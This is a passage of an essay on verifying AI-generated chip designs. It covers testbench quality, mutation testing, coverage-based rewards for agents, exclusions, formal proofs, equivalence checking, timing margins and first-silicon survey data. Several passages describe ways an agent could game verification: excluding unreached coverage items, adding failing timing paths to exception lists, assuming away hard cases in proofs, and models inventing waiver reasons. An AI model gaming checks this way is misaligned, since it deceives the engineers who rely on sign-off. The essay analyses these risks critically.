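OpenTitan's tests are good by the standards of public hardware. For *NotSoTiny* (2025), Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues took designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational program that manufactures many people's small circuits together. They removed one module at a time and asked language models to write the missing module from the surrounding code. They first tried grading the results with each project's own testbench.

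Ghorab and colleagues audited the testbenches because the results looked too good. Among modules that compiled, 95% to 97% passed, while on other benchmarks many modules that compiled failed their tests. The median project had about 67% code coverage and a single assertion. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

They therefore graded the models by equivalence checking against the original module. The best of 11 models wrote code that compiled in 87% of the tasks, but its module was equivalent to the original in only 23%. This standard is somewhat harsh, because the models had to infer what the missing module did without a specification, and a module could differ from the original in ways that don't matter. But harmless differences probably don't explain most of a gap that large.

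Counting assertions is also a crude way to grade a testbench. One assertion inside a loop can compare a million outputs with a golden model, while 20 assertions can all check that a signal isn't undefined. It is better to run the testbench on a broken design and see whether it reports an error.

### Planting bugs to grade the tests

Mutation testing does this systematically. A tool makes many copies of the design, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. It then runs the tests on every mutant. A test that fails on a mutant has "killed" it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original.

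In the faulty adder, changing the plus to a minus makes 15 + 15 come out as 0, so the second test kills that mutant. Changing "sum > 16" to "sum > 15" doesn't affect the result of any of the four tests, so that mutant survives. To kill it, an engineer has to find inputs on which the two versions differ, which means inputs that sum to 16, such as 8 + 8. Working out the right answer for 8 + 8 shows the engineer that the mutant is correct and the design is wrong.

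Mutation testing also exposes missing checks. If the testbench never checked y, all the mutants would survive, even with 100% code coverage. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) found software test suites with 100% coverage and a mutation score of only 4%.

Mutation testing can produce mutants that no test can kill. Once the designer has corrected the adder, for example, changing "sum > 15" to "sum >= 16" has no effect on its behavior. On a large design it's hard to tell such mutants from ones that survive because the tests are weak. In *VeriBugBench* (2026), the original testbenches for a set of Verilog designs exposed 2,256 of 7,358 candidate mutants, and extended testbenches exposed 2,608. We can't tell from these counts how many of the remaining 4,750 change a design's behavior. Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, because in its simplest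 form it reruns the regression for every mutant.

Planted bugs may be easier to catch than real ones, as they were for the AI reviewers in RTLReviewBench. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) warns that easy mutants can inflate the mutation score. Mutation testing is also poor at revealing features the designer forgot, because a tool can only change code that exists.

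Coverage and mutation scores may help a team choose a model, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular set of tests from that model will catch real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, and the correlation for mutation scores was the same. Among test suites from a single model, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was usually below 0.2.

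When the models saw the buggy code instead, coverage had little relation to bug detection, even across models. One method was supposed to treat matching text as equal even when it was stored in different kinds of object, but a bug made it return "false". A model that read the buggy code wrote a test requiring "false". An agent that reads the faulty adder could likewise write a test that expects 8 + 8 to give 0. *Spec2Cov* (2026), which describes an agent system for raising code coverage, recommends hiding the design from the model until it starts filling coverage gaps. That protects the first batch of tests but not those the model writes later to reach the target.

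### Rewarding an agent for coverage

Coverage is a tempting goal for an agent because a simulator can calculate it automatically after every attempt. Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda (2026), in *CovR*, trained small language models to pursue it. For a testbench in the right format that ran successfully, the reward was

0.15 + 0.85 × coverage

where coverage is an average over several kinds of code coverage. The reward depended in no way on finding bugs. That was a deliberate division of labor, since the model wrote only the inputs, and other AI systems supplied the reference model and the checks.

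Abdelatty and colleagues added the trained model to two existing verification systems and tested them on two sets of designs. On average, coverage rose by 18.95 percentage points, but the share of testbenches that caught all ten planted bugs in a design rose by only 1.19 points. On the harder set of designs, that share didn't rise for either system, and for one it fell from 1.2% to zero.

Catching all ten bugs is a strict standard, and a testbench that improved from four to nine wouldn't count. With better inputs, the share of testbenches that passed a correct design fell by 4.46 points. Abdelatty and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the AI-written reference models that the weaker inputs had never triggered. Part of the value of better inputs was therefore that they exposed faults in the checker, but if nobody repairs the reference model, the team just gets more false rejections.

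Vedantam's agent reached 100% functional coverage on three small designs, from starting points of 67% to 92%. It read the coverage from the simulator's report instead of relying on the model's account, which is a sensible precaution. But the data check in its loop used fixed inputs, not the tests the model had written. Vedantam acknowledges this and writes that a test could reach the target with invalid inputs and that nobody measured how often this happened. A manual check of one generated test found no errors.

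A separate monitor in the same project did find a real bug, in a testbench that Vedantam had written by hand and had been using for more than 50 days. The queue had separate clocks for writing and reading, and the testbench sometimes timed its reads by the wrong one, which corrupted the data. Coverage did not reveal the problem. The monitor found it by comparing the data that went in with the data that came out.

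AgentDV, the system that hardly touched the encryption, keeps a gap-filling test only if it runs and adds coverage. It would discard a test that adds no coverage but checks an important result more strictly. Goli and colleagues report how many of AgentDV's tests pass on clean designs, but they didn't plant any bugs to see whether the tests would catch them.

Coverage and bug detection can rise together. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) describes a tool that writes tests for the software surrounding AI agents. Across ten projects, the tool raised line coverage by an average of 13.9 percentage points and branch coverage by 17.3. Its tests also caught more mutants, which are small faults inserted deliberately to measure how well tests detect bugs. Some of these mutants were in code that the original tests had run without detecting them, so the new tests must also have checked the code's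 behavior more thoroughly.

Tests can score well and still consistently miss certain kinds of cases. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests written by four language models for Java functions. About a fifth failed to compile or run successfully, and failing tests can still add to coverage. The tests that did run favored ordinary inputs. They tried a missing value in only 35% of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative number in 24%. For a chip, the equivalent omission might be a reset in the middle of a transfer, which an experienced engineer would check first.

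These results give little support for using coverage alone as an agent's goal. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write software tests and gives coverage no weight in the reward, because rewarding it "invites gaming" with checks that accept almost any answer. The mutation score makes up 80% of the reward, and the other 20% comes from the tests passing on the correct code. Coverage is still useful for directing an agent to code that no test has reached. When deciding whether to accept the agent's tests, it seems better to grade them on planted bugs the agent has never seen, for the same reason that a team keeps some tests secret from an agent that writes designs.

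### Exclusions

An agent can also meet a coverage target by shortening the list of things to cover. If it excludes every item the tests haven't reached, coverage rises to 100% with no new tests.

Many exclusions are legitimate. *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification* (2026) reports that one read-only memory accounted for 26% of the missing toggle coverage in an open-source graphics processor. The memory's write signals could never change, so no test could have closed that gap.

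But people are often wrong about what is impossible. *GateTruth* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written RTL, requires its testbenches to kill at least 95% of mutants, and an earlier version of the paper reported that all 60 testbenches did. The maintainer had excluded 72 mutants after reasoning by hand that they behaved just like the original designs. When someone later ran the tests on them, the tests killed 36, proving that those mutants behaved differently. The other 36 survived, but nobody had shown that they behaved like the originals, so counting them could have lowered the scores.

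An agent has more opportunity to make this mistake, and an incentive if its task is to reach 100% coverage. *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification* (2026) classified the coverage gaps that one agent left. On an Ethernet controller, 80% of the gaps were reachable, but the agent had failed to generate the realistic network traffic needed to reach them. The agent also proposes exclusions for engineers to review. An engineer who approves them without checking may exclude gaps that the agent failed to reach but that better tests could.

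The graphics processor team had good rules for preventing this. Each exclusion had to cite the line of code that made the item unreachable, and the team always reported reachable but untested items as uncovered. Before applying the exclusions, a program also checked that no test had ever reached an excluded item. Its first run found two faulty exclusions, one of which had been in force for weeks.

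*Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (2026) requires a formal proof for every exclusion, because language models sometimes invent reasons to waive an item. Its system proved more than 21,000 items unreachable, with no false exclusions, and its reported "effective" coverage was at least 99.3%.

A correct proof that code is unreachable can still hide a bug. If the adder's designer had compared the sum with 15, as intended, but had given the sum only four bits instead of five, the sum could never exceed 15 and the line that applies the cap could never run. A formal tool would correctly prove that line unreachable, an agent would exclude it, and the coverage report would show 100% even though the circuit never caps the sum. A test of 15 + 15 would expose the bug, but the report would no longer give anyone a reason to write it. *Integration-First Structural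 Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) advises that unreachable code deserves "an explicit decision rather than a silent exclusion". For the adder, that means asking the designer why the line is there.

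## Formal proof and physical rule checks

A formal tool that proves a line of code unreachable gives the same result whether a person or an agent wrote the line. The same is true of equivalence checking, timing analysis and layout checks, so these should carry over to AI-made designs better than any other part of sign-off. People may still need to understand a design that passes them.

### Proving things about an arbiter

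Suppose two parts of a chip, A and B, share a memory that only one of them can use in any clock cycle. An arbiter is the circuit that takes their requests and grants the memory to one of them. The team writes two properties for a formal tool to prove:

- P1: The arbiter never grants the memory to both A and B in the same cycle.
- P2: If A or B keeps asking, it gets the memory within two cycles.

The first design always gives A priority. P1 holds, but P2 fails, and the tool returns a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the property. A and B both make requests in cycles 1 and 2, and the design grants A's request both times. An engineer can confirm the failure by replaying those two cycles in a simulator.

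The second design stores one bit that records who got the last grant. If both ask, the other one wins:

| A asks | B asks | Last grant | Arbiter grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Either | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Either | A |
| No | Yes | Either | B |
| Yes | Yes | B | A |
| Yes | Yes | A | B |

No row of the table grants the memory to both requesters, so P1 holds. The requester that loses has priority in the next cycle, so P2 holds too. The table covers every state the arbiter can be in, so the proof is unbounded, meaning that it holds however long the chip runs.

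On larger designs a team may get only a bounded proof, like the one that covered just the queue's first eight cycles. Suppose a third arbiter, for a product in which B can tolerate delays, gives A priority but counts how long B has been waiting and grants B the memory after 200 cycles. The designer forgot to withdraw A's grant in that cycle, so A and B both hold a grant. A bounded proof of P1 over 100 cycles succeeds because it stops before the error can occur, but the chip may corrupt its memory the first time A keeps B waiting for 200 cycles.

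Tools often obtain unbounded proofs by induction, showing that a property holds at reset and that no single step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. The check on single steps also covers states the design can never reach. If other logic always resets the counter at 150, the faulty grant at 200 can never happen and P1 is true, but the tool may still start from a count of 199 and report a failure. Someone then has to supply an invariant, an extra fact such as "the counter never exceeds 150", which the tool also proves and uses to rule out the unreachable states.

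A proof can also succeed only because the property's precondition can never occur, which engineers call a vacuous proof. Suppose the property is "if B asks and A doesn't, B gets the memory", and someone has told the tool to assume that A always asks. The proof would then succeed even for an arbiter that never gives B the memory. Engineers usually guard against this by making the tool also produce an example in which the precondition occurs, as Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues did for their AI-written assertions.

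That remedy doesn't help when an assumption rules out only some of what can happen. Darbari's *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* gives a good example. Darbari, who runs Axiomise, a company that sells formal verification, had written a reusable set of properties for RISC-V processors, mostly one per instruction. The property for "branch if equal" requires the processor to continue at the branch address when two registers hold the same value. The testbench calculates that address from the instruction instead of reading it from the design, because a check against the design's own address would pass even if that address were wrong.

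Darbari tried the properties on Ibex, which was still under development. The older core it came from had known problems with debugging, so Darbari first ran the proofs under the assumption that no debug request ever arrives. Every instruction property passed, three quarters of them within about seven minutes and the slowest in 12 to 24 hours. When Darbari removed the assumption, about 57 properties failed, almost all because of one bug. If a debug request arrived while the processor was decoding an instruction, the processor failed to execute that instruction properly. The earlier proofs were correct, but they could not reveal this bug because they excluded debug requests.

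### Why proofs get expensive

Each bit of storage can be 0 or 1, so a circuit with n storage bits has up to 2ⁿ states. A tool that could visit a billion states per second would need:

| Storage bits | Possible states | Time to visit them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the second arbiter) | 2 | No time at all |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | About 580 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |

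The small five-stage processor that Hsu's agent built has 1,607 storage bits in its 7-nanometer version, which allow up to about 10⁴⁸⁴ states.

Formal tools avoid this problem by working with formulas. In symbolic simulation, a tool feeds the variables a and b into an AND gate and gets the formula "a and b", which covers all four combinations of inputs in one run. For an adder, the formulas stay manageable even with 32-bit inputs. For a multiplier, they can grow too large for any computer, so engineers split the proof into smaller steps. If that doesn't work, the tool may run for days and return neither a proof nor a counterexample.

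*From Simulation Bottlenecks to Formal Confidence* (RISC-V International, 2025), a post promoting LUBIS EDA's formal tools, lists this problem among the drawbacks of formal verification. It also describes the method as "eliminating chances of undetected bugs", which is true only of bugs that violate a property somebody wrote, under the stated assumptions.

Still, the post gives a good example of what a proof can add. A processor should raise an error if it branches to a misaligned address, but only if it takes the branch. One core checked the address first and raised the error even for branches it wasn't going to take. Simulation would have found this only if someone had combined a misaligned address with a false condition. A property for the branch instruction covers that combination automatically.

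### Intel's Core i7

Formal proof has replaced much of the simulation for at least one important part of a commercial processor. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel checked the execution cluster of its Core i7, the part that carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 internal instructions. The team used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing of the cluster. The proofs took about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say the team was about as large as a typical simulation team, or slightly larger.

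One reason to try this was that simulation can cover so little. A simulation of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. One machine would need more than 30 years to simulate one second of operation. Before tape-out, a large server farm simulated the equivalent of a few minutes of the real chip's operation in total.

Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, the fewest for any cluster in the design. Tests of the full chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute two of the five to proofs that the team hadn't finished in time, and three to incorrect formal specifications:

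- One specification treated an error condition as unimportant when it wasn't.
- Another bug lay in the agreed protocol between two clusters. The execution cluster followed the protocol correctly, but the protocol itself produced the wrong kind of error.
- In the last case, both the RTL and the formal specification had inherited material from an earlier project, and both missed the same intended change.

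The last case is the familiar problem of a design and its reference sharing a mistake, which even a rigorous proof cannot detect.

To catch wrong assumptions, the team used software that turned every assumption about the cluster's surroundings into a checker that ran during simulations of the full chip. If the rest of the chip violated an assumption, the checker reported it. Kaivola and colleagues found this extremely useful, and it led them to correct many assumptions. A similar checker on Ibex would have reported a violation the first time a test sent a debug request.

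They also explain why many teams get less from formal verification. If a team simulates a block thoroughly before adding proofs, the simulation finds most of the bugs first, and the proofs seem to add little. The team also can't cut much simulation, because coverage-driven testing relies on hitting unlisted cases by accident while pursuing the listed ones. Removing the proved items from the list means the tests hit fewer of those unlisted cases.

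*Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had been standard in virtually all Intel Core projects for two decades. Bar Kama and Kaivola used symbolic simulation in a new way, to look for places where secret data might leak. They found potential leaks in the execution cluster that had gone unnoticed through years of proofs that the cluster calculates the right results.

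### What AI can safely write

At Intel, people wrote the invariants. The one for the Core i7 cluster had roughly 800 parts, and Kaivola and colleagues describe finding such invariants as "something of a black art". This looks like an ideal job for a language model, because nobody has to trust the model. If it proposes a false invariant, the proof fails and the team loses some computing time, but if the proof succeeds, it doesn't matter who thought of the invariant.

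The tool doesn't check whether the properties and assumptions are right. An agent told to prove P2 for the first arbiter could assume that A never requests the memory twice in a row. The tool would then correctly report a proof, and the proof wouldn't be vacuous, because B still requests the memory and gets it. The assumption is one line long, and somebody who knows how A behaves could reject it in seconds.

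Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification First*, a sponsored post from Axiomise, argues that deterministic engines must always check AI output, and that only engineers can define what a design is for. Axiomise has an obvious interest in this view, but the argument is sound. The person who signs should therefore probably spend time reading the properties and their assumptions, and leave the proofs to the tool. A few dozen properties and their assumptions are short enough to read, while the RTL for one Intel cluster runs to a few hundred thousand lines.

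### Equivalence checking and AlphaEvolve

Equivalence checking needs no list of properties. The only requirement is that the new version behave like the old one.

To compare RTL with a netlist, the tool matches up their storage bits, then checks that both versions calculate the same next value for each pair. If the two versions start in the same state and every pair passes, their states will always match, so the tool doesn't have to explore long sequences of cycles. For example, if the RTL calculates "a and (b or c)" and synthesis builds "(a and b) or (a and c)", the tool looks for inputs on which the two differ and finds none. If synthesis had left out the second half, the tool would return a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 as a counterexample.

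The proof doesn't show that the RTL is right or that signals in the netlist arrive on time. It also gets harder when an optimization moves storage bits within the circuit, because the bits in the RTL and the netlist no longer match one to one.

Google has used an AI system to make the kind of circuit change that equivalence checking is well suited to verifying. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent in which language models propose changes to code, automatic evaluators score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further proposals. Google used the agent to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in its AI chip, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), without changing the circuit's function. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog to remove some unnecessary bits, and Google put the change into an upcoming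 TPU.

Google DeepMind required the proposal to pass "robust verification methods" but didn't name them. The accompanying white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, adds that TPU designers validated the change and that synthesis tools, which run later in the process, had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

Removing bits from a circuit is easy to check but also easy to get wrong. Take a circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 15 and stores the sum in eight bits. The sum never exceeds 30, which fits in five bits, so an equivalence checker can prove that dropping the top three changes nothing. Suppose an agent then drops a fourth bit because, in this chip, the inputs never exceed 7. The checker will reject the change, with 8 + 8 as a counterexample, unless someone adds the assumption that inputs stay below 8. With that assumption,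 the proof is valid for this chip. If another team later reuses the circuit with larger inputs, the proof won't cover them, and any sum above 15 will be wrong.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year later, describes the agent as a regular tool for designing TPUs. In the report, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, mentions a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of TPUs. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how anyone checked the circuit. If engineers proved it equivalent to a simple version, they only need to understand the simple version, so it hardly matters that the circuit is counterintuitive. Such a proof is the best argument for accepting a design that nobody understands.

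A comparable check isn't always available for software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) used the agent to speed up code that computes on encrypted data. A programmer reviews the best result before merging it, because proving automatically that the new code matches the old is "currently an unsolved research problem". Relying on tests alone would be risky, because an evolutionary search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure and may produce fast code that is subtly wrong (InfoQ, 2026).

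### Layout rules and wiring

Formal proofs treat a chip as ones and zeros, but the factory has to build it from metal and silicon. The factory supplies the layout rules, because it knows what its machines can make reliably. Design-rule checking tests the layout against these rules, and layout-versus-schematic comparison tests it against the netlist. The two checks catch different mistakes:

| Mistake | Layout rules | Comparison with the netlist |
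|---|---|---|
| Two separate wires run too close together | Fails | Passes |
| Two wires that should be separate overlap | May pass, as one wide wire | Fails |
| The netlist has a wrong connection, and the layout copies it | Passes | Passes |

Hsu's four layouts had no layout-rule violations. But the rules for the two 7-nanometer layouts came from ASAP7, an academic process, so those two, like Verkor's layout, couldn't be manufactured.

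### Timing and margins

Hsu's 7-nanometer runs also show how to read a timing report. The main figure is the slack, the time left over on the slowest path:

slack = clock period − time the slowest path needs

Hsu's agent laid out the same RTL twice, with different targets for the clock period:

| | First target | Tighter target |
|---|---|---|
| Clock period | 676 ps | 640 ps |
| Slack | +9.17 ps | −6.65 ps |
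| Time the slowest path needs | 666.83 ps | 646.65 ps |
| Highest clock speed | 1.50 GHz | 1.55 GHz |
| Paths that are too slow | 0 | 27 |

The first layout passes with 1.4% of the clock period to spare, and the second misses its 640-picosecond target by 1%. The second is still faster, because the layout software chose gate sizes to suit the tighter target. The 1.55 GHz in the title of Hsu's paper comes from the second layout. Hsu openly says that this layout missed its target, and the figure is a fair estimate of what the design can do. But if 640 picoseconds had been a requirement, the team would have had to reject the layout.

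Hsu concluded that resizing gates couldn't fix the slowest path and that going faster would require changes to the RTL, which the rules of the run didn't allow. An agent under pressure to pass might instead add the 27 slow paths to the timing tool's list of exceptions. The list is meant for paths whose timing doesn't affect the chip's results, but the tool ignores any path on it. The report would then be clean even though the chip sometimes calculates wrong answers. Such exceptions need the same scrutiny as the assumptions behind a proof.

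A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value before the next storage element has captured it. The hold check tests for this, and the first layout passed it with 14.27 picoseconds to spare. Hold failures are especially dangerous to miss because slowing the clock doesn't fix them. They depend on timing around a single clock edge, whereas a chip whose signals arrive too late can still work with a slower clock.

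All these delays vary with voltage and temperature, and some wafers come out of the factory with faster transistors than others. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis at several process corners, combinations of extreme conditions such as slow transistors with a low supply voltage. If delays at the slow corner were 10% longer than in Hsu's first report, the slowest path would take about 734 picoseconds and miss the 676-picosecond target by 58. Hsu gives a single slack figure for each layout, not one for each corner.

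Teams also reserve a safety margin for effects that the analysis models poorly, such as small irregularities in the clock or the aging of transistors. A margin of 30 picoseconds would turn Hsu's pass into a failure by about 21 picoseconds. Too large a margin wastes speed, while one that is too small lets through chips that fail on a hot day or after three years of use. A timing tool applies whatever margin it is given, so people who know how the chips behave in practice have to choose it.

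### Radio circuits that nobody can explain

Radio-frequency chips are a practical test of the claim about understanding, because engineers already manufacture some circuits they can't explain. The metal in these circuits looks like a QR code, a grid of small tiles that are either filled or empty, whereas conventional designs use shapes such as spirals and straight lines.

*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes the work of Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Their program starts from a simple shape, changes tiles at random on up to seven layers of metal, simulates the result each time and keeps any change that helps. The search is limited to layouts that a factory can make, and Tower Semiconductor has manufactured some of the chips. Chenna says that "we do not have any explanation for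 why these geometries work". The program uses random search and no machine learning, so "AI-designed" is a loose description, but whoever has to accept the result must still judge a design without knowing why it works, as they might with one produced by AI.

Other groups do use AI. Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, generated filters with a model similar to an image generator and had two of the filters made. One replaced a conventional filter whose gaps were too narrow for the fabrication rules. Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, trained a neural network on simulated layouts and used it to guide a search for a filter layout on a 13-by-13 grid that would pass low frequencies and block high ones. Measurements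 of the filter they built closely matched the simulation. It passed signals up to 7 GHz with little loss and let through less than 1% of the power above 9.5 GHz.

It seems reasonable to accept such a filter without knowing how it works. It has no memory and no transistors, so engineers can measure its response at each frequency, and that response usually changes smoothly from one frequency to the next. A sweep across the band therefore captures most of what matters to the connected circuits. In a processor, by contrast, two states that differ by one bit can lead to completely different behavior, and a lab can try only a tiny share of the states.

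Even for a filter, measurements apply only to the conditions under which they were taken. Another metal structure nearby might change the response, and it's hard to predict how much without some idea of where the fields are strong. Zhou and colleagues then mapped the electric field above their filter with a glass probe. They found a continuous path for the signal, with some tiles joined only at their corners, and field patterns that resembled those of conventional filters. These findings partly explain how the filter works, which measurements at the input and output alone would not have done.

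Understanding a design matters most when it fails. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 seven tiled layouts that had missed their specifications. The model could change at most 12 tiles in each and request five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. In one, it worked out that a block of metal was connected only to ground, disconnected it and attached it to the signal path. Changing two tiles in this way reduced the share of power lost from about 17% to 10%, close to what the model had predicted.

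In a separate test, the model correctly traced how the metal was connected in all 22 layouts, but it came within 15% of the intended frequency for only three of the eight that a search program had designed. Only two of its first attempts at repair met the specification, so the repairs depended heavily on the simulations. Zhou and Sengupta didn't test whether random edits with the same number of simulations would have done as well.

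An optimizer makes errors in a simulator more dangerous. Suppose the simulator is a few percent too optimistic about some layouts and too pessimistic about others. A search that tries thousands of layouts and keeps the one with the best simulated result will tend to pick one for which the simulator is too optimistic. Layout rules can also be unreliable for an optimizer's designs. If the factory derived them from the shapes that people usually draw, they may be too lenient for unusual ones, such as tiles that touch only at a corner. Manufacturing and measuring a sample can expose both kinds of error, since the finished part's behavior doesn't depend on the simulator or the rule book.

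Zhou and Sengupta found an error of this kind in their own data. They had given the model a table of how simple shapes behave, which overstated the losses in straight lines by a factor of 1.4 to 2 because they had simulated each shape above too narrow a strip of ground. The error couldn't cause them to accept a bad repair, because each layout had to pass a full simulation. But they reported no measurements of manufactured repairs, so an error in the full simulator could have gone unnoticed.

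## How often signed-off chips fail

Most signed-off designs are manufactured and measured, and the measurements usually reveal something the earlier checks missed. Siemens reports that 5% of custom-chip respondents in its 2026 study with Wilson Research Group reached production without a respin, down from 14.4% in 2024. According to Verification Academy, the study had 604 participants, 320 working on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs.

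The decline began earlier. The table below adds results from Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020), Siemens EDA's *Part 12* (2022) and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

| Survey | Custom chips with no respin | Custom-chip projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 68% |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

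Verification Academy reports that 98% of FPGA respondents in 2026 had at least one non-trivial bug escape into production, up from 87% in Siemens EDA's *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report* (2024). An FPGA can be reconfigured after it ships, so its makers may reasonably release it with less certainty. Verification took 49% of project time for custom chips and 51% for FPGAs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the escaped bugs.

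The survey counts rounds of manufacture before production, so it does not show that 95% of the chips on sale are defective. A respin usually means that somebody found the problem in a laboratory before the chip reached customers. The survey also misses some failures, since a chip that needed no respin can still ship with unnoticed bugs. First-silicon success is therefore a poor estimate of how often sign-off accepts a faulty design.

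### Why teams make a chip again

Some respins are planned. Semiconductor Engineering reports that budgets for certain leading-edge designs include the cost of a respin, and quotes Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys saying that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A team that planned to make three versions would lower the first-silicon success rate even if everything went as intended.

Siemens names logic and functional errors as a major cause of respins for 2026, alongside firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing. Its public summaries give no percentages, and only registered members can open the charts in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026). In the 2020 survey, functional flaws were the leading cause. The tuning of analog circuits, which work with continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros, was named by 41% of respondents, safety features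 by 11% and security features by 10%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a respin can have several causes.) SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the 2022 causes in order as functional flaws, analog, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work).

Coverage targets and golden models are mostly meant to catch functional flaws. A team could do that work perfectly and still need a respin because of a badly tuned amplifier. Such respins seem to have become more common. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that the share of respins involving functional errors was stable or falling in 2024, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. Projects that used formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins, though teams that can afford formal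 specialists probably do other things well too.

Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors "due to changes in the spec", then explained that somebody had misunderstood the specification, which is a different problem. Rerunning the tests deals with a late change, but it may not help if the tests were based on the same misunderstanding.

### How much weight the 5% can carry

Five percent of 320 people is 16. Even if all 320 answered the question, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Chance alone probably can't explain the fall from 14.4%, but several other factors could.

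A change in how survey respondents are recruited makes one of the reported falls less reliable, but Siemens EDA's documents disagree about which one. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that the surveys from 2007 to 2022 recruited from industry lists, including Verification Academy's own members, and that a sample provider has supplied screened respondents since 2024. That would make the fall from 24% to 14% the less reliable comparison. However, the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says the 2024 sample was drawn from industry lists. If so, the change came between 2024 and 2026, and the fall from 14.4% to 5% is the less reliable one. The 2026 document is probably the better guide because it was written to settle this question, but the contradiction leaves some doubt.

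The 2026 sample also includes many people working on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. More of the companies designing chips are also new to it. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, who runs the study, argued in 2025 that the decline was worst among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips instead of designing them. These newcomers could lower the overall success rate even if no experienced team got worse.

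Bigger chips would also lower the share that are right the first time. Suppose a chip has 100 parts, each with a 98% chance of being right the first time, independently of the others. All 100 will be right about 13% of the time. With 150 such parts, the figure drops to about 5%. That is roughly the fall between 2024 and 2026, and in this example it happens without any decline in the quality of checking.

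Siemens has a commercial interest in these findings. The headline of Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* came from a Siemens executive who was also presenting the company's new verification tools. To its credit, Siemens says the study doesn't establish what causes the decline. Most participants were using AI in some form, but the survey can't be used to determine whether it made things better or worse.

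Siemens' preferred explanation is that failures increasingly come from interactions between parts that each passed their own checks. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens EDA, 2026) describes some of these interactions as "never stated explicitly until bring-up exposes them" (bring-up is when engineers first power up a new chip). This explanation is plausible, but a survey can't show that it's right. Individual failures are more informative because an engineer can investigate whether more checking would have caught each one or whether nobody had written down what to check.

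### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster way of dividing. It works like long division in base 4, except that the processor picks each digit of the answer from a lookup table. Let p be the remainder at some step and d the divisor. The table supplies a digit q between −2 and 2, and the processor calculates

next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The digit doesn't have to be exact, because a negative digit in the next step can correct one that was slightly too large. But later digits can correct the error only if p/d stays between −8/3 and 8/3 (about ±2.67). If p is 2.6 times d, the right digit is 2, and the next ratio is 4 × (2.6 − 2) = 2.4, which is within the limit. If the table supplies 0 instead, the next ratio is 4 × 2.6 = 10.4, and later digits can't correct the error.

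Five of the table's 2,048 entries could cause wrong answers because they held 0 instead of 2. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table from the chip's transistor pattern, seen under a microscope, and finds 16 missing entries, of which 11 have no effect. Divisions very rarely use the other five. About one random division in 9 billion gives a wrong answer, so a team would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

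No sensible amount of extra random testing would have fixed that. Checking the table directly would have been easy, because each entry has to satisfy a known inequality and a program could test all 2,048 almost instantly. The catch is that whoever wrote the program would have needed the right inequality, and there are three accounts of what went wrong:

- Intel said that a script for loading the table into the circuit left out some entries.
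- Robert Colwell, the architect of the later Pentium Pro, wrote that engineers shrank the table shortly before release, under pressure from management. They had a proof that the change was safe, but the proof was faulty and the testers trusted it.
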